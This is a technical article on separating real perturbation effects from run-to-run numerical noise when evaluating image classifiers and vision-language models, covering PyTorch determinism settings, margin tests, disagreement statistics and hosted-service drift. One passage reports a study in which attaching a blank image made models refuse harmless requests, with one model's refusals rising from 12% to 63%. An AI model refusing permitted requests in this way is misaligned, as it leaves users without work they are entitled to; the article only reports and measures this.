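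TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for speeding up trained models, compiles a model into a program called an engine. During the build, it times several implementations of each layer and keeps the fastest combination. NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, a page of the TensorRT 11 documentation, warns that when implementations have similar timings, system noise can affect which is chosen, so two builds of one model will typically not give bit-identical results. The simplest remedy is to build the engine once and use the same file for clean and perturbed images. If a rebuild is unavoidable, an editable timing cache can store the implementation chosen for each layer and make the next build use it. Since version 11.0, the model must also specify the precision of every tensor, so the builder no longer chooses precision, but it still chooses implementations by speed.

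Finally, the processor can affect the result, because newer CPUs can add more numbers in a single instruction, which groups the sum differently. Schlögl and colleagues tested nine CPU designs from Intel and AMD and got five different outputs when each CPU had two cores, but only three when each had 16 or more. With the work split among more cores, each core had too little to use its widest instructions. Moving to a larger cloud machine with the same type of processor can therefore change the logits.

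### Same machine, other batch size, other platform

"Repeatable" can refer to three different kinds of agreement, and an experiment can have one without the others.

Same-machine repeatability means that the same tensor, weights, batch size and software give the same bits on the same machine every time. Agreement across batch sizes means that an image gets the same logits in a batch of one as in a batch of 64. Agreement across platforms means that another processor or software version gives the same logits.

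The CPU results of Schlögl and colleagues show how much the first and last of these can differ. They saw no variation between runs on any of their 64 CPU platforms, yet each model produced between 3 and 16 different outputs across those platforms. So a lab that repeats its clean run on a CPU and gets bit-identical outputs still doesn't know whether another lab's CPU would produce the same ones.

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists the forward pass, the computation from input to output, as deterministic for all four attention backends. This means only that repeating the same calculation gives the same result. An image may still get different logits in a batch than on its own, and according to the same documentation, results aren't guaranteed to match between backends.

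The backward pass, which computes the gradients that many adversarial attacks need, is nondeterministic by default in three of the four backends. Such an attack can therefore produce slightly different images on two runs with the same seed, even if the model always classifies a given image the same way.

### The PyTorch settings

PyTorch 2.13 has no single switch that covers everything above. These are the settings that matter for running a trained model:

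| Setting | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torch.manual_seed(0)`, with matching seeds for Python and NumPy | Random draws | All rounding differences | Negligible |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | Which convolution algorithm runs | Whether that algorithm repeats exactly | Possibly slower convolutions |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True` | Convolution algorithms that repeat exactly | Every other operation | Possibly slower convolutions |
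| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | Convolutions and other operations that have a deterministic version | Batch size, number format, hardware, PyTorch release | Often slower, and can stop the script |
| `sdpa_kernel(...)` | Which attention backends may run | Differences between batch sizes | Slower attention if it excludes the fastest backend |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.conv.fp32_precision = "ieee"` | Full single precision in convolutions | The order of additions | The speed gained from TF32 |
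| `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction = (False, False)` | No half-precision partial sums, and no splitting of long sums, in bfloat16 matrix products | Choice of routine for each batch size | Some speed |

Setting a random seed has no effect on an ordinary classifier in evaluation mode, because it draws no random numbers. Seeds matter when a perturbation adds random noise or when a vision-language model samples its output tokens. If the noise is added in the data loader, the loader's worker processes need seeds too.

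Turning off benchmarking makes PyTorch select the same convolution algorithm every time, and `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes sure that algorithm gives the same result every time. A convolutional model needs both, but it doesn't also need `cudnn.deterministic`, because the second setting already covers convolutions.

The strict setting raises an error when the script calls an operation that has no deterministic version. Adding `warn_only=True` keeps the script running, but the fused attention backends (all except the plain "math" one) then print a warning and go on using their nondeterministic code. The strict setting also disables one of the fused backends, cuDNN, even when the model computes no gradients. If someone turns on strict mode only for the perturbed run, the attention layers may use a different backend than they did in the clean run. The settings have to be in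 place before the clean run, and they belong in its saved record.

How much the strict setting slows inference depends on the model. Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured 161 microseconds for the deterministic version of one indexing operation and 12.8 for the ordinary one. A whole graph network that uses this operation heavily took 3.92 milliseconds to run once, instead of 2.17. An image classifier that hardly uses such operations should slow down less, and timing a hundred batches both ways to check takes only a few minutes.

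In the same experiment, 1,000 repetitions gave identical outputs when the deterministic setting was on in both training and inference. When it was off during inference only, about 12% of the output values differed. But the researchers also got an error when they requested a deterministic version of an operation that the documentation had led them to believe had one, and they concluded that the documentation may be wrong or incomplete. So it's safer to compare two sets of saved logits than to trust the setting.

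### The batch-size confound

Suppose an experimenter runs 50,000 clean images in batches of 64. The perturbation script handles one image at a time, as attack code often does, and passes each perturbed image to the model on its own. Every comparison between a clean and a perturbed output then includes a change in batch size as well as the perturbation.

Researchers can detect this problem by running the sham images through the model in the same way as the perturbed ones, here one at a time, and comparing their logits with those of the clean run. A repeat clean run will not expose it, because both clean runs use batches of 64 and may agree in every bit. Comparing tensor hashes doesn't help either, since the pixels are the same whatever the batch size.

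The script can avoid the confound altogether by saving the perturbed tensors and batching them the same way as the clean ones, in the same order. The order matters because 50,000 images don't divide evenly into batches of 64, so the last batch holds only 16. Shuffling the dataset for the perturbed run would put a different 16 images in that batch. Padding the last batch to 64 and discarding the extra outputs also works.

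Compilation can create a similar mismatch within a single run. According to *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch's older just-in-time mode runs the model uncompiled for the first few batches while gathering information, then switches to optimised code. Running a few warm-up batches and discarding their outputs keeps the first images from being processed differently from the rest.

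### When a rounding difference can change a label

The saved logits show which labels are at risk. Let a be the highest logit for an image and b the second highest, so that the margin is a − b. Suppose that changing the batch size, or anything else in the arithmetic, moves no logit by more than d. The highest logit can then fall to a − d at the lowest, and no other logit can rise above b + d. The gap between them is at least

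(a − d) − (b + d) = (a − b) − 2d.

If the margin is greater than 2d, this gap is positive and the label cannot change.

To get a value for d, the experimenter can run the same clean images under both conditions and take the largest change in any logit. Say the largest change between batches of 64 and single images is 0.002. Any image with a margin above 0.004 is then safe:

| Image | Two highest logits | Margin | Worst case | Can the label change? |
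|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 and 3.200 | 0.800 | 3.998 and 3.202 | No |
| 2 | 3.612 and 3.607 | 0.005 | 3.610 and 3.609 | No |
| 3 | 3.612 and 3.609 | 0.003 | 3.610 and 3.611 | Yes |

The number of images with margins of 0.004 or less is an upper limit on how many predicted labels a change of batch size can alter. If 12 of 50,000 images have such margins, accuracy can change by at most 0.024 percentage points.

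The real number will usually be lower, because the worst case requires the top logit to fall and the second-highest to rise by the full amount at once. If all the logits rise by 0.002, the label doesn't change. But a value of d measured on clean images may not hold for perturbed ones, which also tend to have smaller margins. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just past the point where two classes tie, so a change of batch size or GPU may undo its success. Applying the margin test to the perturbed logits as well shows how many reported successes could be undone this way.

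Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, starts from a probability instead of a worst case. If each logit moves independently by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the chance of a changed label is

P = Φ(−margin / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.001, image 3 would change its label about 1.7% of the time.

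He then tested this formula by multiplying random matrices on an Nvidia GPU and treating the 1,024 outputs as logits. He ran each input once alone and once in a batch of 16. The formula predicted that batching would change which output was highest in about 136 of 10,000 trials for bfloat16 and 17 for float16. He found no such changes in either format.

Yashwanth explains the overshoot by correlated errors, which tend to move the logits together. That may be part of it, but the correlation was much weaker for bfloat16, where the formula overshot by more. The coarseness of the format probably matters too. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, while the measured σ was 0.0012, so most outputs must have been identical and a few must have jumped by a whole step, which a normal distribution describes badly. The experiment shows that changing the batch size can alter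 the outputs without changing which one is largest. It can't supply a flip rate for a real classifier, because it tested one multiplication with random numbers, and a trained network has many layers in which differences can grow or shrink.

### How often labels change

Schlögl and colleagues tested 75 platforms and found that one input to one model could give up to 26 different sets of class probabilities across them. All 11 GPU platforms gave different results from one another, and 39 of 99 GPU outputs varied between runs on the same machine. But they also report that labels rarely changed on natural images, and that accuracy on a test set does not reveal the deviations.

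An example in their slides shows why. Two Intel processors labelled a picture "shirt" with confidence 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave the same label with confidence 0.98742346. For another picture, which they had searched for, the Intel processors gave "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011 and the AMD processor gave "coat" with 0.49999996. The numerical difference was small both times, but only the second picture had a margin small enough for the label to change.

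In *A Differential Testing Framework to Evaluate Image Recognition Model Robustness*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) used their tool, DeltaNN, to run three ImageNet classifiers on 5,500 images and count label changes as they varied one part of the set-up at a time. No labels changed when they moved between four GPUs, from a server card to a mobile chip, or when they changed the compiler's optimisation level, even though the highest level permits shortcuts that break the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic. This is good evidence that rounding rarely changes the labels of ordinary photographs, but zero changes in 5,500 images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.05%, or about 27 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

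The same paper reports that up to 72% of labels changed when the team converted models from one software framework to another. (The paper attributes the 72% to ResNet101 in one place and to MobileNetV2 in another.) They traced one milder case, in which 4% of labels changed, to a conversion tool that had slightly altered the weights. When they restored the original weights, all the labels matched. Deterministic settings would not have helped in that case because the two runs used different models. Experimenters who have to convert a model should do so before the clean run and use the converted version throughout.

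Outputs from different manufacturers' hardware may also differ by more than rounding. Wen and colleagues assembled 100,000 artificial models from pieces of real ones and ran them on random inputs, counting two outputs as equal if they matched within a small tolerance. Outputs from AMD and Intel accelerators matched those from an Nvidia H200 in 99.8% and 99.6% of cases, compared with 95% for a Huawei accelerator and 86% for a Mac. Some of the mismatches came from faulty implementations of individual operations. We can infer little about labels on photographs from random inputs to artificial models, but such differences can be far larger than the values of d that come from reordering a sum.

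*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) treats a changed prediction on different hardware as a fault. For each scan, an algorithm searched for a small alteration that left the prediction correct on one GPU but made it wrong on two or four. The search succeeded 21% to 43% of the time across two vision models. These rates don't measure how often ordinary scans changed labels, because the search moved images towards a tie between two classes until rounding could decide the result. Running only the most sensitive layers in higher precision cut the success rate for ResNet-18 on two GPUs from 27% or 22%, depending on the software, to zero.

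The study also tested unmodified inputs, but only text-based medical questions given to a language model. Between 25% and 46% of the outputs changed when the model ran on two GPUs instead of one. Rounding has many more chances to change generated text than a class label, because the model chooses each word separately and one changed word can alter everything after it. A vision-language model that writes long answers may behave more like this language model than like a classifier.

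Studies that report only average accuracy find less variation. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, states that nondeterministic GPU operations "do not affect the resulting accuracy" on common corruptions, but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible even if a few predicted labels change, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel in the average. Even if rounding made ten correct predictions wrong in a set of 50,000 images, accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

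Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured how nondeterministic operations affect average accuracy, though for graph networks rather than images. They ran their models 10,000 times with nondeterministic operations and got an average of 405 correct answers out of 500, the same as with deterministic operations. Their headline figure, that standard tests may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%, comes from runs in which they deliberately loaded the GPU with other work to provoke errors, so it does not estimate ordinary run-to-run variation.

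They also repeated a simple two-class calculation 1,000 times on inputs at or very near the tie between the classes. The answer varied close to the tie but not a short distance away, as the margin condition predicts. They warn that a wrong answer may appear only once in a thousand identical runs, so two clean runs that agree cannot rule out a rare flip.

For an ordinary classifier on one type of GPU, rounding probably does not explain a drop of several accuracy points. It could plausibly explain the result when the claimed effect is a handful of changed labels, when the classifier's top two classes have nearly equal scores on the perturbed images, or when the two runs used different hardware or software.

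### One repeatable result among several

Forcing deterministic algorithms gives the same one of the possible results on every run, but it doesn't make that result more accurate or more typical than the others. Schlögl and colleagues note, for example, that TensorFlow's determinism setting uses the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. That choice doesn't take into account how typical the algorithm's result is.

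Their P100 produced four different outputs when the software could choose the algorithm. Suppose that for some borderline image, three of the four would give the label "dog" and one "cat", and that the forced setting happens to select the one that gives "cat". Every clean run then gives "cat". If a perturbation with almost no effect tips the image to "dog", the experiment records a label flip that anyone can reproduce on the same machine, although most of the other algorithms would have labelled the clean image "dog".

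Another lab could use the same settings on a different GPU, which may support different algorithms, and find no flip for that image in any of a hundred runs. Both labs would report zero run-to-run variance from inference. Deterministic settings are still worth using because they make faults much easier to trace and let the experimenter compare a sham pass bit for bit. But to find out how many labels depend on the algorithm, the experimenter has to vary it.

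## Measuring how much outputs change when nothing is perturbed

A change in a model's answers is evidence that a perturbation had an effect only if it is larger than the change between clean runs. To measure the latter, the experimenter does a repeat clean run, which processes the same unmodified images again under the conditions that the perturbed run will use. The difference between the two clean runs' outputs is the experiment's noise floor.

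### The repeat clean run

The repeat run should differ from the first in every way that the perturbed run will, apart from the perturbation. If the perturbed run will use a new session, a different machine or a different batch size, or will happen on another day, the repeat should too. A new session matters because some software chooses its convolution algorithms again each time it starts. Calling the model twice inside one loop is the easiest way to repeat a run, but it doesn't capture this variation.

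1. Run the clean images and save every output.
2. Run them again under the conditions planned for the perturbed images.
3. Match the two sets by image identifier and compare them image by image.
4. Report the number of changed labels and the number of images, along with the spread of the scores.

For a classifier, a useful summary of the spread is the median, 99th percentile and maximum of the change in any logit. These figures can show variation even when no label has changed. The maximum is also the value d in the margin test, in which only images with a margin of 2d or less can change label.

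Comparing average accuracies is a poor substitute for step 3. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why, using text-only tests of language models. He splits the variance of a score A, over questions x and random draws ε, into two parts:

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

The first part, data noise, comes from differences in difficulty between questions, so a different set of questions would give a different average. The second, prediction noise, comes from the model's ability to answer the same question differently on different runs. Repeating a clean run measures only prediction noise. Wang warns that the standard deviation of a few average scores can be a quite inaccurate estimate of this noise, and that question-level results give a much better one.

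The same idea works for images. If the model gets an image right with probability c, two independent runs differ in correctness with probability 2c(1 − c), which is twice the variance of a single run. So if a share u of N images changes between right and wrong, the standard deviation of accuracy from run to run is about

√(u / 2N).

If 20 of 500 images change between right and wrong, u is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.63 percentage points. If ten of those images change in each direction, the two average accuracies are identical, so comparing them would not reveal any of the changes.

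### Choosing the number of repeats

Testing more images gives a more precise flip rate for the whole set, while running each image more times shows which images are unstable.

Suppose an image gets its usual answer on most runs and another answer on a small share of them. The table shows the chance that a given number of runs will include both answers.

| Share of runs with the other answer | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
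|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The share of images that "ever changed" therefore grows with the number of runs, so it can't be compared between a study with two runs and one with ten. The share of disagreeing pairs of runs is comparable because averaging over more pairs estimates the same quantity as a single pair does, only more precisely. Five runs, for example, give ten pairs per image.

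For a classifier with deterministic settings, two runs in separate sessions are a sensible start. If their logits match bit for bit, more repeats on the same machine will probably add little, and testing another batch size or GPU is more useful. A model that samples its answers needs more runs. Averaging K runs divides the prediction noise by √K but doesn't reduce the data noise, so extra repeats eventually stop helping. In one comparison of two language models on coding tasks, Wang found that the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise, so it would take about 36 repeats to make the two equal. That ratio comes from text, and an ordinary image classifier has far less prediction noise to average away.

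### What zero flips can show

Two clean runs that agree on every image don't prove that the flip rate is zero. Let r be the true probability that a randomly chosen image changes its label between two runs. The chance of seeing no flips in n independent images is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

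because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero flips in 10,000 images thus gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%. Zero in 500 gives 0.6%. If one label does flip, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The n in this formula is the number of independent images. Running the same 1,000 images ten times doesn't raise n to 10,000, because a machine that reproduces its rounding exactly will give the same outputs every time. Neighbouring video frames, or several crops of one photograph, aren't fully independent, so they add less to n than the number of frames or crops. The bound covers only the conditions that the two runs sampled, so it doesn't apply to another GPU.

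Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on the size of the effect being claimed. At that rate, three labels in 10,000 can change without any perturbation. This is negligible if the perturbation changes 500 labels, but a serious problem if it changes only four.

### Why subtracting the clean flip rate can mislead

When clean runs disagree, subtracting their flip rate from the flip rate under the perturbation can give a badly wrong estimate of the perturbation's effect, even a negative one.

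Suppose a model labels a clean image "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, and a perturbation makes it answer "cat" every time. A clean answer and a perturbed answer then disagree 10% of the time. Two clean answers disagree when one is "cat" and the other is "dog", which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Subtracting the clean disagreement rate from the perturbed one gives 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, even though the perturbation had an effect.

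The trouble is that the perturbation changed the noise as well as the answer. To account for both, let p_k be the probability of answer k on the clean image and q_k its probability on the perturbed one. Let D be the chance that two independent draws disagree, which is one minus the chance that they match:

D(clean, perturbed) = 1 − Σ p_k q_k

D(clean, clean) = 1 − Σ p_k²

D(perturbed, perturbed) = 1 − Σ q_k²

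Doubling the first and subtracting the other two cancels the ones:

2D(clean, perturbed) − D(clean, clean) − D(perturbed, perturbed) = Σ p_k² − 2Σ p_k q_k + Σ q_k² = Σ (p_k − q_k)².

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when the perturbation leaves every answer's probability unchanged. For the cat, it gives 2 × 0.10 − 0.18 − 0 = 0.02, which matches (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)². More examples:

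| Clean probabilities | Perturbed probabilities | D(clean, perturbed) | Plain subtraction | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows show the same change in opposite directions. Subtraction makes the change look harmful in one row and gives a negative value in the other, while the identity gives 0.02 in both. The model in the third row ignores the image and picks one of two answers at random with equal probability, so half its answers change even though the perturbation has no effect.

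Halving the identity puts it on the scale of a flip rate, where 1 means a complete and certain change of answer. If the clean and perturbed answers are equally noisy, plain subtraction gives exactly this halved value. An experimenter can check whether they are equally noisy only by repeating the perturbed run as well as the clean one.

Squaring makes moderate shifts look small. In the fourth row, the most likely answer changes, but the halved value is only 0.04. It is therefore worth reporting both the identity and how often the most common answer changed.

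### Estimating it from a few draws

When a model samples its answers, we can't observe p and q directly, but we can estimate each D by counting pairs of answers. With m clean answers to an image, there are m(m − 1)/2 distinct pairs, and the share that disagree estimates D(clean, clean). The perturbed answers give D(perturbed, perturbed) in the same way. For D(clean, perturbed), we pair every clean answer with every perturbed one and take the share that disagree. Estimating all three requires at least two answers per condition.

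Suppose the model answers cat, cat, cat, cat, dog on five clean calls and cat on all five perturbed calls. Four of the ten clean pairs disagree (0.40), and none of the perturbed pairs disagree. Of the 25 mixed pairs, five disagree (0.20). The estimate is 2 × 0.20 − 0.40 − 0 = 0, so these ten calls provide no evidence of an effect.

Putting the observed frequencies straight into Σ(p_k − q_k)² gives an estimate that is too high on average, because chance differences between the two sets of draws get squared and added. Here that estimate is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. With m clean and n perturbed draws, the average excess is D(clean, clean)/m + D(perturbed, perturbed)/n. Counting distinct pairs of draws avoids this excess.

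Estimates for single images are rough and often negative. The experimenter should keep the negative ones when averaging over images, because replacing them with zero would raise the average. The identity also holds for averages over a dataset, as long as all three rates come from the same images.

The identity requires independent draws. Some experimenters give the clean and perturbed calls the same random seed so that the model draws the same random numbers for both. This reduces noise in a direct comparison, but the identity doesn't apply to those matched pairs. Pairing only answers with different seeds solves the problem.

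### Temperature zero

Vision-language models often need these corrections because they normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers to the same input can still differ between runs at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token.

When two candidate tokens are almost tied, rounding may decide which is most likely. Jung and colleagues show that such a small change can lead to larger differences later in the output. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, described a robot scene in identical words for an original image and a slightly brighter or darker copy, until it wrote "a" for one and "another" for the other. It then predicted different actions. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and type of image change, the two highest probabilities differed by less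 than 0.3 at 93% of the tokens where the two texts diverged, compared with 12% of the other tokens. Slight changes to the images caused these divergences, but rounding can also decide such near-ties.

The margin test for classifiers doesn't work for long generated answers. In the same study, the model's confidence in the clean run hardly predicted which images' answers would flip, perhaps because generating a long answer involves many near-ties.

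Some evidence on repeatability comes from text-only tests, such as the medical questions whose answers often changed when a language model ran on two GPUs. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whether attaching a blank image makes vision-language models refuse harmless requests. They state that the commercial models they tested were not deterministic even at temperature zero, and that no provider offered a working seed.

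Their repeated baselines give a rough idea of how much refusal rates vary when nothing is perturbed. Each baseline is the share of 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that a model refused. These requests were also text-only, although the models accept images. In two collections at most a few days apart, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% and then 10%, GPT-4o-mini refused 12% and then 13%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 11% both times. Qwen3-VL-8B, which the team ran on its own servers, refused 51%, 54% and 53% in three collections.

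These are changes in averages, so they set only a lower limit on the number of answers that changed. Part of the change may also come from the language model that judged whether each reply was a refusal, since it had no fixed seed either. Running the judge twice on the same stored replies would show how much of the change comes from the judge. Variation of two or three points would obscure a one-point effect, but it is small compared with the effect Zhang and colleagues were measuring, a rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 12% to 63%.

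Exact repeatability is possible when the experimenter controls the machine. Jung and colleagues ran their open-weight models at temperature zero with a batch size of one, fixed seeds, deterministic kernels and TF32 turned off. When they repeated one complete setting, all 1,040 generated answers were the same. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as about 0.3%, if the generations count as independent. However, their method for reducing flips was sensitive to tiny numerical differences. It relies on directions calculated from the model's internal activations, and recalculating these on a GPU could shift the method's score by several points, even though the values agreed to one part in a million.

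Customers of a hosted service control very little of this. The service may batch a request with other customers' requests, so even the batch size can change between calls.

Where the model's probabilities are available, experimenters can score the answer options directly, as Wani and colleagues do. This method doesn't use generated text, so a near-tie between tokens early in an explanation can't change the result. It suits multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't measure what a user would see from a model that reasons at length before answering.

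### Flip-rate studies and their controls

Several studies from 2026 report how often vision-language models change their answers when an image changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The studies differ in how well their controls separate the effect of the image change from run-to-run variation.

In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 687 pairs of images in which a small edit, such as adding an object or changing a printed number, changes the correct answer. A model that uses the image should change its answer too. As a control, they made edits of the same size in parts of the image irrelevant to the question.

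| Model | Answers changed by a relevant edit | Answers changed by an irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% |
| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% |

The irrelevant edits are a good control for the claim that models respond to the relevant detail and not to just any edit. But they also change pixels, so they can't show how much outputs vary when the image stays the same. The study ran at temperature zero with no seed, through a service that offers many companies' models, and reports no rerun of the unedited images. So GPT-5-mini's 40% could reflect sensitivity to irrelevant details, variation between calls, or both.

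The disagreement identity gives an upper limit on the noise without a rerun. Since the sum of squares can't be negative, D(clean, clean) is at most 2D(clean, perturbed). Two clean runs of Qwen3.6-Plus should therefore disagree on no more than about 4% of these images, sampling error aside. For GPT-5-mini the limit is 80%, which rules out very little.

Variation between calls may have played a part. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3, the only two models run with full reasoning, have the two highest rates in the last column. Longer reasoning has more points where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied and two generations can diverge. With five models this is only a guess, but rerunning the unedited images would be an easy way to test it.

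Noise also affects the study's main measure, the collapse rate. This is the share of image pairs for which the model gives the same answer to both images, counting only pairs where it gets at least one right. Random answer changes lower this rate, making a model look more responsive to the image. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and advise interpreting a low collapse rate together with the control.

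Wani and colleagues used graded controls to test the effect of text written over an image. A caption recommending an answer changed 19.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, random characters in the same place changed 6.4%, and an empty box changed 4.3%. Covering part of the picture therefore explains only a small part of the caption's effect. The study did not repeat the clean run on identical images, but this matters less than it would in other studies because, with its scoring method, only rounding can vary between runs.

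#### Counting an image as flipped if any trial flips it

Some studies test several perturbed versions of each image and count the image as flipped if any version changes the answer. Jung and colleagues appear to have used this method, with 15 versions per image, to get flip rates of 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 under slight exposure shifts. Each added version makes it more likely that an image will be counted as flipped because of ordinary run-to-run variation.

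If run-to-run variation alone gave each call an independent 0.7% chance of differing from the clean answer, about 10% of images would show at least one difference in 15 calls, which would account for GPT-5.5's entire rate. A 1.6% chance per call would account for Claude Opus 4.8's entire rate.

Real variation is unlikely to be spread so evenly. In the study by Wani and colleagues, shifting the image sideways changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer in 6.2% of trials, and the number of trials suggests about eight shifts per image. If every image had been equally likely to produce a changed answer, around 40% of images would have done so at least once. Only 16.8% did, so the changes were concentrated in a minority of unstable images. If call-to-call variation clusters in the same way, its average rate would have to be higher than 0.7% to explain the GPT-5.5 result.

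The exact rerun of 1,040 answers doesn't show how much the commercial models' answers vary between runs, because it used an open-weight model on the team's own hardware. An experimenter could measure that variation by sending each clean image 15 more times and applying the same "any flip" rule. This takes as many calls as the perturbed run and gives a directly comparable figure.

#### One baseline shared by every comparison

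In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave four models brain scans of 90 patients and asked which of two kinds of tumour each patient had, with "unsure" as a third option. They then changed the order of the slices or the wording of the prompt, but not the slices themselves. At temperature zero, reordering the slices changed 3.3% to 57.8% of the diagnoses, depending on the model, the type of scan and the new order.

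To check one source of variation, the study shuffled the slices in three different ways for three of the models. GPT-5.4 changed 11.1%, 8.9% and 5.6% of its diagnoses on one type of scan. That spread combines the effect of the particular shuffle with variation between calls. The study reports no second run in the original order, so the smallest flip rates are hard to interpret. With only 90 patients, a rate of 3.3% is three patients, and even a repeat run with no changes would leave an upper bound of 3.3% on the flip rate between identical runs.

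A single baseline run can also distort every comparison made against it. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, are for GPT-5.4 on T2 scans, the scan type on which it was less accurate.

| Change | Diagnoses changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices reversed | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Slices shuffled | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Tumour slices first | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Tumour slices last | 7 | 1 | 6 |
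| Order of diagnoses swapped in prompt | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Prompt rephrased | 8 | 2 | 6 |

All six changes made the model more accurate. The original slice order could have been a bad one, but the last two changes kept that order and also improved accuracy. As Khoramfar and colleagues point out, a model with low baseline accuracy has more wrong answers to correct, but ordinary repeat runs should still produce as many new errors as corrections on average, however accurate the model is.

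An unlucky baseline run could explain this pattern. If GPT-5.4 happened to get a few patients wrong that it usually gets right, each of the six later runs would tend to get those patients right, and accuracy would appear to rise in all six comparisons because of the same baseline errors. The baseline also included eight answers of "unsure", and some of the changes may have come from those. A second baseline run on the same 90 patients would show whether accuracy rises without any change to the input.

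The study also shows why a flip rate needs an upper reference point. By the formula for D, a model that picked among the three options at random would change its answer two thirds of the time. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, changed 67.8% of its diagnoses on T2 scans when the prompt named the two tumours in the opposite order, so it was no more consistent than guessing.

### Hosted services that change over time

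A company can update a hosted model, or the software around it, between the clean run and the perturbed run. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues documented this problem in *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), before vision-language models were common. They sent three sets of images to three commercial computer-vision services over 11 months. The services behaved inconsistently and their responses changed over time, and the providers did not clearly document either.

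Those were earlier-generation image-labelling services, so the study can't show how often today's services change. Zhang and colleagues' repeated collections in August 2026 are more recent, but they span only days and mainly capture variation between calls. In response, the team collected both sides of every comparison in a single job and never compared results from different dates.

Even within a single job, the service can drift between conditions if the script sends all the clean images first and all the perturbed ones afterwards. Interleaving removes most of this risk by sending the clean and perturbed versions of each image close together in time, in random order. Suppose a provider makes a change that lowers accuracy by two points. If the change happens between a block of clean calls and a block of perturbed ones, the experimenter attributes the whole drop to the perturbation. If it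 happens halfway through an interleaved run, both conditions lose about one point and the difference between them stays roughly right. Random order matters because a fixed order could match a regular pattern in the service, such as the second call reusing work from the first.

Each call should also start a new conversation. Zhu and colleagues tested showing a model the edited image in the same conversation where it had answered about the original. On a related measure, Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer in 39.2% of cases, compared with a collapse rate of 6.8% when the calls were separate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost unaffected. Repeated clean calls in one conversation could therefore agree because the earlier answer is in the model's context, which would make the measured noise floor too low. The noise floor will also be too low if any software between the script and the model returns a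 saved answer to an identical request, because the repeats will match without the model running again.

#### Dated snapshots

Many providers offer a model under a general name, which may point to a newer version next month, and also as a dated snapshot, which should keep the same weights. Experimenters should use the snapshot if there is one and record its full name. Khoramfar and colleagues report using snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025 and GPT-5.4 from March 2026.

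A snapshot fixes the model but not necessarily the hardware, the serving software or any filter placed around it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much these other factors can matter for one open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, by running it both on their own servers and through a commercial host. In each of four conditions, one to three of 100 answers switched between "refused" and "complied". Differences this small are unlikely to explain a large effect, but they show that identical weights can give different answers, and a provider could change set-ups without changing the snapshot's name.

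Providers also retire old snapshots, after which nobody can repeat the run, so researchers should save the raw replies in full, along with the time of each call and any version information the service returns.

#### A clean set at the end

The last safeguard is to send part of the clean set again when the experiment is over. Some answers will differ from those at the start simply because the model varies between calls, so the experimenter needs at least two calls per image at each end. The disagreement identity then applies with time in place of the perturbation:

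2D(start, end) − D(start, start) − D(end, end).

Suppose pairs of calls made close together disagree 4% of the time, both at the start and at the end. If a call from the start also disagrees with one from the end 4% of the time, the estimate is zero and there is no sign of drift. If they disagree 7% of the time, the estimate is 0.06, or 3% on the scale of a flip rate.

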